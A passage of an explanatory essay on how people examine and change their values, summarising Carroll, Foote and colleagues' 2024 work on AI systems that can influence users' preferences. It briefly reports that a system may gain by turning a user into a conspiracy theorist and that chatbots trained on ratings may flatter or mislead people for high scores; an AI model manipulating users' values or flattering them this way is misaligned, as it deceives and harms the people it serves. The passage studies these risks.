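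The woman seems able to rig her inquiry. She can choose whether to ask an admiring junior colleague or her blunt sister if she is a born teacher, and she can avoid asking why she sulks when a trainee thanks someone else. A record from before the inquiry, such as an old diary of what she enjoyed, would help. But if she had no settled value at the time, she can't learn from the diary which one to have.

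The remedy also conflicts somewhat with Ammann's second criterion, that people should be able to redirect a change in their values as it happens. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. If the woman makes her inquiry impossible to steer, she also can't steer it away from a bad result.

### Whose values should judge an influence?

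In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) assume that an AI system knows exactly what a person wants now and what they would want after any influence. They find that even with this knowledge, it remains unclear which of those wants the system should serve.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob is initially horrified by the idea and scores it at −100. Once the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he scores each further exposure at 100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time of each exposure, three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is better than leaving him alone. The system should never show him the theories if it goes by his original values, but it always should if it goes by his new ones.

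In this case, the original Bob seems obviously right. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could describe a man who dreads his first piano lesson and later loves to play, where the influence can look desirable, so the scores alone don't distinguish the two cases.

Always siding with the earlier self doesn't work either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man named Derek longs to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, and then hates it once he becomes one. A system that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

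Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find a fault in each:

| Judge the influence by | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The values held at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to satisfy, as with Bob |
| The values held at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The values held at the start | People can't change their minds, or end up like Derek |
| The values they would have developed without the system | The system can't help them do better than that, and may still push them elsewhere |
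| The values held at each moment, with no departure from how they would have developed anyway | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The values held now, looking only one step ahead | The system ignores later costs, as with clickbait |
| One set of values chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and serving it may still change the person's values |
| Every set of values the person could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only option that none of them counts as a loss |

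They compare the usual training of chatbots on human ratings to the second rule. People rate an answer after reading it, so a chatbot may get high ratings by flattering or misleading them.

The last rule is the most interesting for the woman because it allows her values to change while protecting both her earlier and later selves. Suppose she could take on no trainees, one or two. These options are worth 5, 6 and 3 by her old values, since one good trainee would save her time and two would take up more time than they saved. They are worth 2, 6 and 9 by the values she would acquire from teaching. One trainee is better than none by both standards. Two would be best by her new values but worse than none by her old ones, so under this rule she should take one.

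Suppose she might instead come to dislike teaching and score the options 5, 4 and 1. Taking one trainee would then be worse than taking none for one of her possible later selves, so under the rule she would take nobody. This is too cautious for ordinary life, since almost anything worth trying could disappoint some possible later self. Carroll and colleagues think designers will have to choose between such caution and making difficult judgments about which influences are acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends whose wants are changing without a general theory of how to do it.

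Their model also can't directly represent a wish about how one's values should change, because it scores only what happens under each set of values. The woman might be happy to come to love teaching through working with trainees, but not through her manager's flattery. Such a wish can change too, but it lets her object to the flattery without first deciding whether teaching is better than finishing projects.

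### Examining one's own values

These views suggest that the woman should keep several interpretations of her late evenings open for a while. She could write down that she may want to teach, to win approval or to avoid going home, and note what she would expect to do over the next month if each were true. This advice follows fairly directly from the fact that people can come to fit their own self-descriptions, but none of the experiments described so far tested whether it leads to more accurate or more lasting conclusions.

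Before announcing a conclusion, she could also check whether she still takes trouble over a trainee's work when nobody will know. Once she has told her colleagues that she is a teacher at heart, they will expect her to act like one, and it will be harder to tell whether she does so because she cares. In the experiment by Strandberg and colleagues, explaining a false answer strengthened its effect. This gives some indirect support for waiting, though nobody in the experiment announced anything to friends or colleagues.

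The evidence for waiting is somewhat better, since most of the shift that Simon and colleagues found among students choosing a job had faded after a week. If the woman decides on a Sunday that salary hardly matters to her, she would be wise to ask herself again the following Sunday before resigning.

Researchers have more directly tested the advice not to begin by listing reasons, and the poster study supports it, although liking a poster matters much less than choosing a vocation. The woman could first notice what an hour with a trainee is like, and only then try to say what is good about it.

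Taking on one trainee for three months would be safer than retraining as a schoolteacher, since she could stop if it went badly. Such a trial fits Ammann's criteria and the last of Carroll and colleagues' rules, though no study described here compared people who tried out a value this way with people who committed at once. A short trial could also mislead her. If she can learn to appreciate teaching only slowly, as Callard's account allows, she may quit in the third month because she has not yet seen what is good about it.
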